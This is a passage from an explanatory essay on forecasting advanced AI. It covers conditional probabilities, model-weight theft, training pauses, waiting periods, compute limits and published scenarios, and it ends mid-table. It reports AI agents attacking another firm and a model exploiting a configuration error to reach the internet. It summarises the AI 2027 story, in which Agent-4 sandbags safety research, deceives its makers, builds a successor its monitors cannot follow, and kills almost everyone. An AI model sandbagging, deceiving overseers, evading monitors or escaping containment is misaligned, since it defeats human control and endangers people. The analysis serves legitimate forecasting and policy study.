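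0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or nearly three times as high. The correct chain is 50% × 82% × 89%. Success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is easy, so the second and third steps become much more likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their figures were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that they would have given far lower figures for some steps taken alone. So the dispute is about whether people who try to condition go far enough. To accept the 16%, a reader has to think that even if researchers already had algorithms that learn almost any task faster than people do, it would be unlikely that anyone could run them cheaply. In such a world, a great deal of money and talent would go into making them cheaper to run, and into chips, power and robots.

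The product is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to individual steps. If the probability of each technical step after the first were raised halfway to certainty, the total would rise about thirteenfold, from 0.4% to about 5%, though the forecast would still be sceptical. Caution about individual steps also compounds over a long chain. A forecaster reluctant to go above 90% on any step will reach at most 35% after ten steps, even if every step is nearly certain.

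### Whether people can answer conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues expect decision-makers to use forecasts more if the forecasts are built around conditional questions. But conditional questions are harder to answer than unconditional ones, which respondents already find hard. AI Impacts gave half its respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The two groups gave different unconditional forecasts.

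Experiments with conditional and combined events have had similar results. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Those who judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations gave a higher probability than those who judged the break alone, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. A plausible cause had made the break easier to imagine. Critics see the opposite error in the ten-step chain, and which error occurs may depend on whether people read a story or a list of obstacles.

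People also confuse the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A. Using counts instead of percentages helps to some extent. When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this type in 1995, 16% of the answers were right if the problem was in percentages and 46% if it was in counts, such as 8 out of every 1,000. Those problems had known answers, unlike forecasts of AI, so the gain may not carry over in full. But researchers can ask about 100 possible futures as easily as they can ask for a percentage.

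An organiser can also check for contradictions by asking for more probabilities than the forecast requires. Suppose a respondent gives the target a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown, 20% with one, and 50% overall. These answers imply a 25% chance of a slowdown. If the respondent put that chance at 60% elsewhere in the survey, her overall figure should be 36%, and the organiser can ask which of the four answers she wants to change.

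## Assumptions about security, pauses and regulation

A forecast that assumes no slowdown usually also makes an unstated assumption about security, because security failures can affect whether a company slows down. If spies copy a leading company's model or its training methods, rivals catch up, and the company has less time for caution. If a company's AI agents break out of the systems meant to contain them, it may have to stop training while it makes repairs, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

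### What thieves can take and who can stop them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. A thief might instead take the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and data that produced the model, which would help more with building its successors. Rivals can also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training their own model to imitate them. This requires access to the model but no break-in.

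Theft changes when the followers would reach an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, but not when a leader going at full speed would. A leader with rivals close behind may be less willing to slow down, so theft matters most to forecasts that allow for a slowdown.

In 2024, researchers at RAND published a scale that ranks a developer's security by the strongest attackers it could probably stop:

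| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*AI 2027* gave its fictional leading company SL3 security by mid-2026. In August, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and judged that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't deserve that rating because neither was secure against current AI agents. The group was unsure how such agents fit into the scale, and thought the companies might rate higher if only the protection of model weights counted. It made this judgement informally, as an outsider, without auditing either company.

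Even a company at SL3 could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if American companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too.

### How long a leader could wait

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind the best American ones. The AI Futures Project's August update puts the gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *How to pace the US frontier*, from the same month, gives four to eight months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models,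 so the best models that anyone can download are probably not much further behind.

The gap would take longer to close if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted American industry, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The arithmetic is

time to catch up = gap ÷ follower's relative speed

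A follower that takes 12 months to close a six-month gap is progressing half as fast as it did when it could copy the leader. The table starts from that case and adds two hypothetical thefts on the day the leader stops.

| What the follower steals | Remaining gap | Follower's relative speed | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | Half | 12 months |
| The training recipe | 6 months | Full | 6 months |
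| The weights | None | Half | None |

The last row overstates what a thief would gain. The thief would still need chips to use a stolen model, and the AI Futures Project roughly estimates that China has 12% of the world's AI compute. But unless China slows down too, anyone who forecasts a year-long American slowdown is also assuming that American companies can keep their secrets for most of that year.

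The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could increase the American lead if companies used the time to improve security quickly. At full speed and with present security, they might build superhuman AI and China might obtain it almost immediately. If they reached that level later but with much better security, they might keep a larger lead. This would require security to improve faster than the followers do.

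### The training halts of 2026

Both leading companies have already lost time to security work.

| Company | What stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted 28 August | At least 10 days |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
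| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Moved from November to January | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause, which came after the company's agents attacked another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

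Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The company says no incident prompted the delay, and that it will extend it if security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) haven't improved enough by January.

OpenAI's two completed pauses total 25 days, but they may have set back progress by less than that, because other research and work on customer products continued in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The loss could also be larger, because many experiments with OpenAI's Astra model stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't estimate the total.

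Delays of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast whose 80% interval covers many years, but they matter more when a forecast has a near deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, spread evenly over the year. A six-week delay at every leading company would move about 7 percentage points of that probability into 2028. A delay at only one company would probably have a smaller effect, because a competitor might get there first. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back.

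### Waiting periods for new models

Companies and governments could also slow AI development without waiting for a security failure. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed "pacing", or improving AI capabilities more slowly without halting training. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

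Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He was describing the benefit of a delay of that length if slowing down achieved it, not estimating how much delay his plan would cause.

The most specific limit now in use is a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for this work, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months.

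A simple formula shows how much these waits differ. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, as in Kokotajlo's method, then researchers limited to older models have an uplift of

1 + (newest model's uplift − 1) × 2^(−wait ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that the newest model makes researchers four times as productive:

| Waiting period | Uplift if uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | Uplift if it doubles every 2.5 months |
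|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 4x |
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 3.8x | 3.6x |
| 60 days | 3.3x | 2.7x |
| 90 days | 3.0x | 2.3x |
| 9 months | 1.9x | 1.2x |

The formula assumes that a company improves its models continuously and would otherwise use each improvement immediately. Since real models arrive in steps, a 14-day rule might have no effect for months and then cause a two-week delay. Overall progress would also slow by less than the fall in uplift suggests, because the company could keep adding chips.

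Still, the table shows why the AI Futures Project likes this policy. A waiting period has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest, and little effect if AI contributes little to its own development. So people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have less reason to object to the policy.

### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project also proposes rules on how companies divide their compute. As a stopgap, the government could make them use all of it to serve customers, which would stop the training of new models. Later they might have to use 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. The group assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute directly for that purpose.

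In August, while preparing a "Plan A Takeoff Forecast", the group added a training delay to its model, which also lets the group estimate the effects of such limits. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a similar version of the model to estimate the effect of cutting a company's research compute to a tenth. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training. AI progress would be about six times slower than if compute were frozen at its existing level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

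The slowdown isn't tenfold because the company keeps its best model and goes on improving its software. Progress slows tenfold at first. As better software makes the remaining compute more productive, progress partly recovers. The post's equations imply that the lasting slowdown is

N = c^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Here c is the factor by which compute falls, and β, as before, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The number ε is the percentage by which research effort falls when compute falls by 1%. If β is very large, N is close to c, so a tenfold cut in compute slows progress almost tenfold. If β is close to zero, N is close to c^ε.

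For illustration, setting β at 1 and ε at 0.55 reproduces the sixfold slowdown:

10^(1.55 ÷ 2) = 6.0

With the same values, halving compute would slow progress by a factor of 1.7. These factors are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of compute on research by polling AI researchers.

The compute rules would leave a company the equivalent of a tenth of its compute for improving AI. If the company had previously used between half and all of its compute for this, the rules would cut that amount five- to tenfold and make progress 3.5 to 6 times slower. The AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years as an example of the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed. In that example, the rules would lengthen the time to roughly five to nine years, ignoring any growth in compute.

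The group nevertheless thinks that the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone, because China would catch up. The rules could hold companies back for longer, but the government would probably drop them first.

By the same formula, routine security measures could slow progress more than the pauses have. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. If every part of AI research needed 20% more compute, a year's progress would take almost 14 months. That is an upper limit, since the monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's work. But the slowdown would last as long as the monitoring, whereas each pause ended within weeks.

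The same cut also causes a shorter delay if it comes late. A commenter on the post had used related equations to model military strikes that destroy 90% of the leading developer's compute and disrupt the supply of chips. In the model, an early strike delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, while a strike just before the end of the superintelligence's training delayed it by six months.

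### International agreement

An agreement that included China would remove the main limit on an American slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that this could gain years and possibly decades. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The delay would last only as long as the agreement. If chip factories kept running while both countries restricted training, each would build up a large stock of chips. If the agreement then collapsed, both could use those chips for training, and progress could be very fast. Countries might also hide data centres from inspectors. A forecaster who expects an agreement should therefore estimate how likely it is to last.

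### Whether to expect a slowdown

A deliberate slowdown looks more plausible than it did at the start of 2026. In August, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In a September account of its research, OpenAI said it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal within days, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

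Governments have taken smaller steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, includes outside auditing. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

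But none of these steps forces a company to slow down. The accord is voluntary, Amodei's proposed law is only an outline, and the ban is only a bill. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto, who writes about the AI industry, concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

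Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter export controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation. If those measures lengthened the American lead, they would allow a longer slowdown. They could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

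Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut a company down. These objections are more about whether the law should pass than whether it will, although start-ups that share them may lobby against it.

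The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence. Scripps News pointed out that Amodei called for slower progress while METR was collecting the data that showed Anthropic speeding up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks a leading company can also raise safety standards across the industry. Anthropic did then delay its next model, which is a greater commitment to slowing down than publishing an essay.

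Short halts at individual companies have already happened, and more seem likely. A rule that slows the whole American industry for a year is much less likely. A multi-year agreement with China is the least likely of the three, because both governments would have to reverse positions they took this autumn.

### "Given a pause" and "if we paused"

Estimates of delay describe how much later AI would reach a given capability because of a pause. A forecast conditional on a pause should also reflect that companies and governments are more likely to pause when AI is advancing fast.

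Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful AI. He changed his mind in 2026, partly because AI had begun "advancing drastically faster". OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its own research as one reason for the steps it took in August. The announcement of a pause is therefore some evidence that AI is advancing quickly.

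The numbers from the earlier treaty example, with a target date of 2030, can also illustrate a pause. Half of the possible worlds are fast, and a pause occurs in 60% of those and 10% of the slow ones. A pause cuts the chance of reaching the target from 80% to 50% in a fast world, and from 20% to 10% in a slow one. The last two rows of the table show the effect of imposing or preventing a pause.

| Out of 100 worlds | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Worlds that reach the target by 2030 | Chance |
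|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where a pause occurs | 30 | 5 | 15 + 0.5 = 15.5 | 44% |
| Worlds where no pause occurs | 20 | 45 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 38% |
| All worlds, if someone imposes a pause | 50 | 50 | 25 + 5 = 30 | 30% |
| All worlds, if someone prevents any pause | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50% |

As with the treaty, AI reaches the target more often in worlds with a pause because most of those worlds are fast. Imposing a pause doesn't change how many worlds are fast, so it lowers the chance from 50% to 30%.

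The two calculations use the same chances for fast and slow worlds but weight them differently:

P(T | pause) = 0.50 × P(fast | pause) + 0.10 × P(slow | pause) = 0.50 × 0.857 + 0.10 × 0.143 = 0.44

P(T | do(pause)) = 0.50 × P(fast) + 0.10 × P(slow) = 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.30

T means that AI reaches the target by 2030. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" for a condition that someone imposes, as distinct from one that someone only observes.

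An official deciding whether to order a pause needs the 30% and 50% figures, but a forecaster estimating the overall probability needs the other pair, because she has to average over the worlds as they are likely to turn out. With a 35% chance of a pause, the correct total is 40.5%, while averaging the 30% and 50% would give 43%.

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown rarely specify whether a slowdown is prevented or simply doesn't happen. The AI Futures Model leaves out government reactions to rapid AI progress, so its results correspond to the 50% figure, the chance if someone prevents any pause. But if 2030 approaches without a pause, that will be a sign that progress was slow, and the 38% figure will have been the better guide. A forecast could therefore describe the technology correctly and still prove too optimistic in cases where no slowdown happens to occur.

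The size of this effect depends on how strongly pauses are linked to fast AI progress. The effect would disappear if pauses were equally common whether progress was fast or slow. A configuration error like the one behind OpenAI's September pause can happen at any speed of progress, although a more capable agent is more likely to exploit it. Pauses caused by such errors are probably weaker evidence of fast progress than pauses governments order because they fear what AI will soon be able to do.

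### Forecasts that change their own conditions

Publishing a forecast can affect whether its condition holds. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and observe that models based on compute increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. An early date might persuade governments to intervene, or investors to pay for more chips and rival companies to move faster. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for a pause.

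The invented forecaster gave a 60% chance of reaching some target by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. She put the chance of a slowdown at 30%, so her overall forecast was 48%. If publishing that forecast alarmed governments and raised the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 40%, assuming her two conditional figures stayed the same. If publishing it instead started a race that cut the chance of a slowdown to 10% and raised the chance of reaching the target without a slowdown to 70%, the overall chance would rise to 65%.

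She could try to publish a number that would remain correct after people had reacted to it. Imagine that the chance of a slowdown always ends up equal to the probability p that she publishes. She then needs

p = 0.60 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p

which gives p = 0.43. If she published a higher figure, the reaction would make the target less likely than she had said, and a lower figure would make it more likely. In practice nobody knows how strongly governments would react, or even in which direction, so a forecaster can't calculate this figure reliably.

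A conditional forecast avoids part of the problem. If governments react by slowing AI down, her 60% was still a reasonable answer to the question she asked. But a race would still meet a condition that excludes only slowdowns, and it would make the 60% too low. The AI Futures Project's August condition, development "as fast as is technically feasible", seems to cover a race already. However, the project's model takes the growth of companies' compute from a separate investment forecast, and if a race pushed investment above that forecast, the model's dates could still be too late.

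## What the published scenarios describe

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events. Writing one requires putting the events in order, giving governments and companies reasons for what they do, and keeping the numbers consistent from month to month. It also requires deciding who might order a slowdown and what they would know or fear at the time, which a forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves open.

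Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from early 2025 and asking what would happen next. They scrapped completed drafts and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A scenario shows the order of events, which a list of separate dates can hide. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American company's model seven months before the company finds signs that a later model is deceiving it. By then China is only two months behind, and the people deciding whether to stop fear losing their lead. Without the theft, they would probably have had more time to be careful.

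Each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI automates coding in 2027 and, if it does, a 45% chance that superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The chance of both is 9%. If she adds the theft of the leading model and the discovery that an AI is deceiving its makers, each with a 50% chance given the earlier events, the chance of all four is about 2%. The longer story may still feel more believable, for the same reason that forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's study overrated the chance of a diplomatic break when it was presented with a cause.

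Her 2% is no reason to dismiss her dates, because AI may still automate coding in 2027 even if nobody steals the model. A detail matters more if the story would change a lot without it.

### The most likely year and the median

An invented forecast shows how Kokotajlo and colleagues could have 2027 as their most likely year for automated coding and still have later medians:

| Year in which AI automates coding | Chance | Running total |
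|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 20% | 32% |
| 2028 | 14% | 46% |
| 2029 | 10% | 56% |
| 2030–2034 | 22% | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for AI to automate coding, but gives a 32% chance that this will happen by the end of that year. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2029.

Readers easily mistook 2027 for the authors' median forecast, because the title of "AI 2027" contains a single year and the introduction calls the scenario their "best guess". An appendix does describe AI progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", but it is referring to the speed of that progress. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten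 weeks to five years.

The last part of the story is also faster than the authors' own median. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when each later milestone would arrive if AI automated coding in March 2027:

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (older, stricter definition) | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
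| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

These figures make superintelligence by December 2027 less likely than not, even if coding is automated in March of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if automated coding came later, they would expect the remaining steps to take longer too, because a delay would suggest that those steps are also harder. A reader therefore can't simply move the whole scenario to a later year.

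### Automated coding and automated research

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The company concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 a model called Agent-3 automates coding.

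The length of coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months since 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if each doubling took less time than the last, AI could complete tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027.

Agent-3 also relies on two improvements in method. In the first, OpenBrain gives a model extra time or runs many copies of it, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to reach them directly. It then repeats the process with the new model. The second lets a model pass long lists of numbers back to itself instead of written words. These lists could carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read them.

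As far as the authors knew in 2025, no leading company had built unreadable reasoning into its best models, probably because it made training less efficient. They guessed that it would be worth the lost efficiency by April 2027. If companies keep using readable reasoning, AI might automate coding just as soon, but its developers would notice deception much more easily. Whether reasoning stays readable therefore affects the scenario's ending more than its dates.

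In the story, automating the rest of AI research takes five more months and requires AI to learn research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 15% chance that the first AI to automate coding could already do the rest, a 55% chance that it would need new kinds of practice task, and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance. If there was a gap, they estimated that human researchers would take four years to close it without AI. With AI's help, their median estimate was under four months. Four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of almost seven months.

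The steps after that depend even more on AI speeding up its own development:

| Step | Time without AI's help (median) | 80% interval | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25x to 250x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250x to 2,000x |

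Together these steps would take about 114 years of human research, but in the forecast they take nine months. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25x, the steps would take about four and a half years, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. Nobody has evidence about speed-ups of this size, so the second half of the scenario is much more speculative than the first.

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, its next model, at about 50 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster because the copies share a limited number of chips for experiments. This requires the company to put research ahead of customers. It keeps its best models to itself from January and sells only a smaller version of Agent-3 from July.

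In the scenario, the milestone closest to general expert-level AI comes between August and November 2027. The AI Futures Project's summary calls it a "superhuman remote worker" and places it after the superhuman AI researcher and before the superintelligent AI researcher.

### The theft and the vote

In AI 2027, China steals the Agent-2 model from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, in February 2027. By then, OpenBrain can stop criminal gangs but not a determined foreign state. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy one piece of the model from each of 25 servers in under two hours. This part of the scenario depends on OpenBrain's security improving more slowly than its models.

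Without the theft, OpenBrain would probably reach automated research at about the same time, but with a larger lead over China. China has only half as much computing power as OpenBrain, and by August its AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. But the stolen model and secrets from a remaining spy keep China within two months of OpenBrain.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to the model, it does better on some safety research, as if it had been deliberately underperforming. Tools that look for patterns inside the model suggest that it often represents deception and takeover when its work doesn't involve them. The evidence is worrying but circumstantial. After an employee leaks it to the *New York Times*, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to decide what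 to do.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

The committee can vote on the problem only if someone notices it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it "very plausible" that nobody would. Events would then presumably continue much as in the race ending. The slowdown ending requires both that discovery and a committee majority willing to act on it. The published text presents the endings side by side, which could make them look equally likely.

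### Two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without changing Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals, and the older models that monitor Agent-5 can't understand what it is doing. Politicians and generals come to rely on Agent-5's advice.

In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments let AI run special economic zones in 2028, exempt from most of the usual rules. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AIs arrange a false peace treaty. Another AI replaces them, and in mid-2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This outcome requires a hidden conflict of goals, years of misplaced trust, and enough robots to keep industry going.

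In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds a model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The government also merges the leading American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

In January 2028, a safer model matches what Agent-4 could do the previous October. A month later, its successor surpasses top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and superintelligence follows in April. Humanity survives, though a small committee controls the AI. This ending depends on researchers taking only about three months to find a way to train AI to have the intended goals. If they had not had the extra computing power, China would probably have taken the lead in the meantime.

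The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. So short a delay might not break the AI Futures Project's November 2026 condition of no "substantial" deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from such a late starting point, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

### An agreement that holds

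*AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. The two countries use the extra decade to work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep its effects reversible.

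In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls this deal, a joint regulatory regime, the plan's "linchpin". A blogger's *Executive summary* compares it to an arms control treaty that still allows research on aligning and controlling AI.

In *AI 2027*, the same two governments fail to make such a deal in time. In the race ending, China asks for a pause and the American president refuses because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider an international inspection agency, but neither country trusts the technology to verify the other's compliance. The two countries sign a treaty only after both have superintelligence. The authors judged the main obstacle to be political. *Plan A* shows what could follow if governments overcame it, but gives little reason to expect that they will.

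The ten-year delay applies to superintelligence, and expert-level AI seems to arrive much earlier. Only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and the interview describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which probably means the economy doubles in size each year. Some people might stop working because they no longer need the money, but AI and robots must still be able to do most existing jobs by then. An agreement like this one could therefore delay superintelligence by a decade while delaying AI that can do most expert work by much less.

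### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a slower account in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended it in July at a machine learning conference in Seoul, in a lecture called *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). By "normal" they don't mean minor. They expect AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they expect the change to reach the economy gradually, in four stages:

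| Stage | Example from software |
|---|---|
| Better methods and capabilities | Language models improve rapidly |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on top of the models |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of using agents produce reliable software |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise around what agents make possible |

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and hasn't really started even in software, one of the first fields to adopt AI agents. He speculates that teams might one day have software written for their own needs instead of sharing one product with billions of people. Many firms might then stop buying software and make their own. Better models alone would not bring this about, because companies would also have to change what they do and whom they hire.

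Narayanan's main evidence is the history of electric power. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced only the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and also involved new training, ways of hiring and labour laws. He thinks AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers will disappoint employers for the same reason.

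He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about deployment, so a person could accept it and still expect expert-level AI in 2028.

However, such a person would have to reject the later parts of *AI 2027*. In Alexander's summary of the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and automates most of the economy by about 2029. The two accounts are closer for 2027 itself. By October 2027 in the scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, partly because AI has also created jobs.

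The scenarios disagree about what happens once AI is much more capable than people. In *AI 2027*, AI directs the building of new factories in special economic zones, telling each worker through a phone or headset what to install, rather than waiting for old firms to reorganise. This is a serious reply to the electricity analogy. A new firm has no old habits to change, so the analogy is strong evidence about existing organisations but weaker evidence about new ones that AI designs and manages. The scenario still depends on governments suspending their rules, and on suppliers, investors and workers cooperating almost immediately.

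Narayanan says his framework holds until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "particularly losing sleep over it". By this standard, METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed would not overturn the framework, because it concerns only the first stage. Stronger evidence would be firms in many industries completing reorganisations in a year or two that used to take decades.

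### Official scenarios for 2030

Governments have published sets of scenarios that cover a wider range. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four courses that AI could take by 2030, from stalled to accelerated progress. The paper was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but doesn't represent its official views. It calls all four scenarios plausible, without ranking them or giving probabilities in its summary. The scenarios draw on expert opinion and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability, and they contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

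The pilot study in that safety report gave probabilities for a separate question about two years of progress, so they can't be used as odds for the OECD's accelerated scenario.

Britain's Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute on a similar set, with five scenarios. They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents them as tools for testing policy, "not predictions". The future may combine elements of several scenarios.

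A department can use such a set of scenarios to look for policies that would work in all of them, but it needs probabilities to judge a policy that helps in only one. Suppose a £100 million programme would prevent £1 billion of damage if AI progress accelerated sharply, and would otherwise achieve nothing. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the chance of that acceleration is above 10%. An official who assumed that five scenarios each had a 20% chance would approve the programme, but the number of scenarios is not evidence of how likely any of them is.

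Broad scenarios are more likely to come true than detailed ones because each covers many possible events. A scenario of stalled AI progress, for example, could come true through a chip shortage, a war or a technical dead end. A few such scenarios could cover nearly every possible future. *AI 2027* describes a much narrower path, so it is far less likely to come true in full, but its detail lets readers find the exact step at which they disagree.

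The table leaves out the official sets because each one contains both slow and fast progress.

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | *AI 2040: Plan A* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
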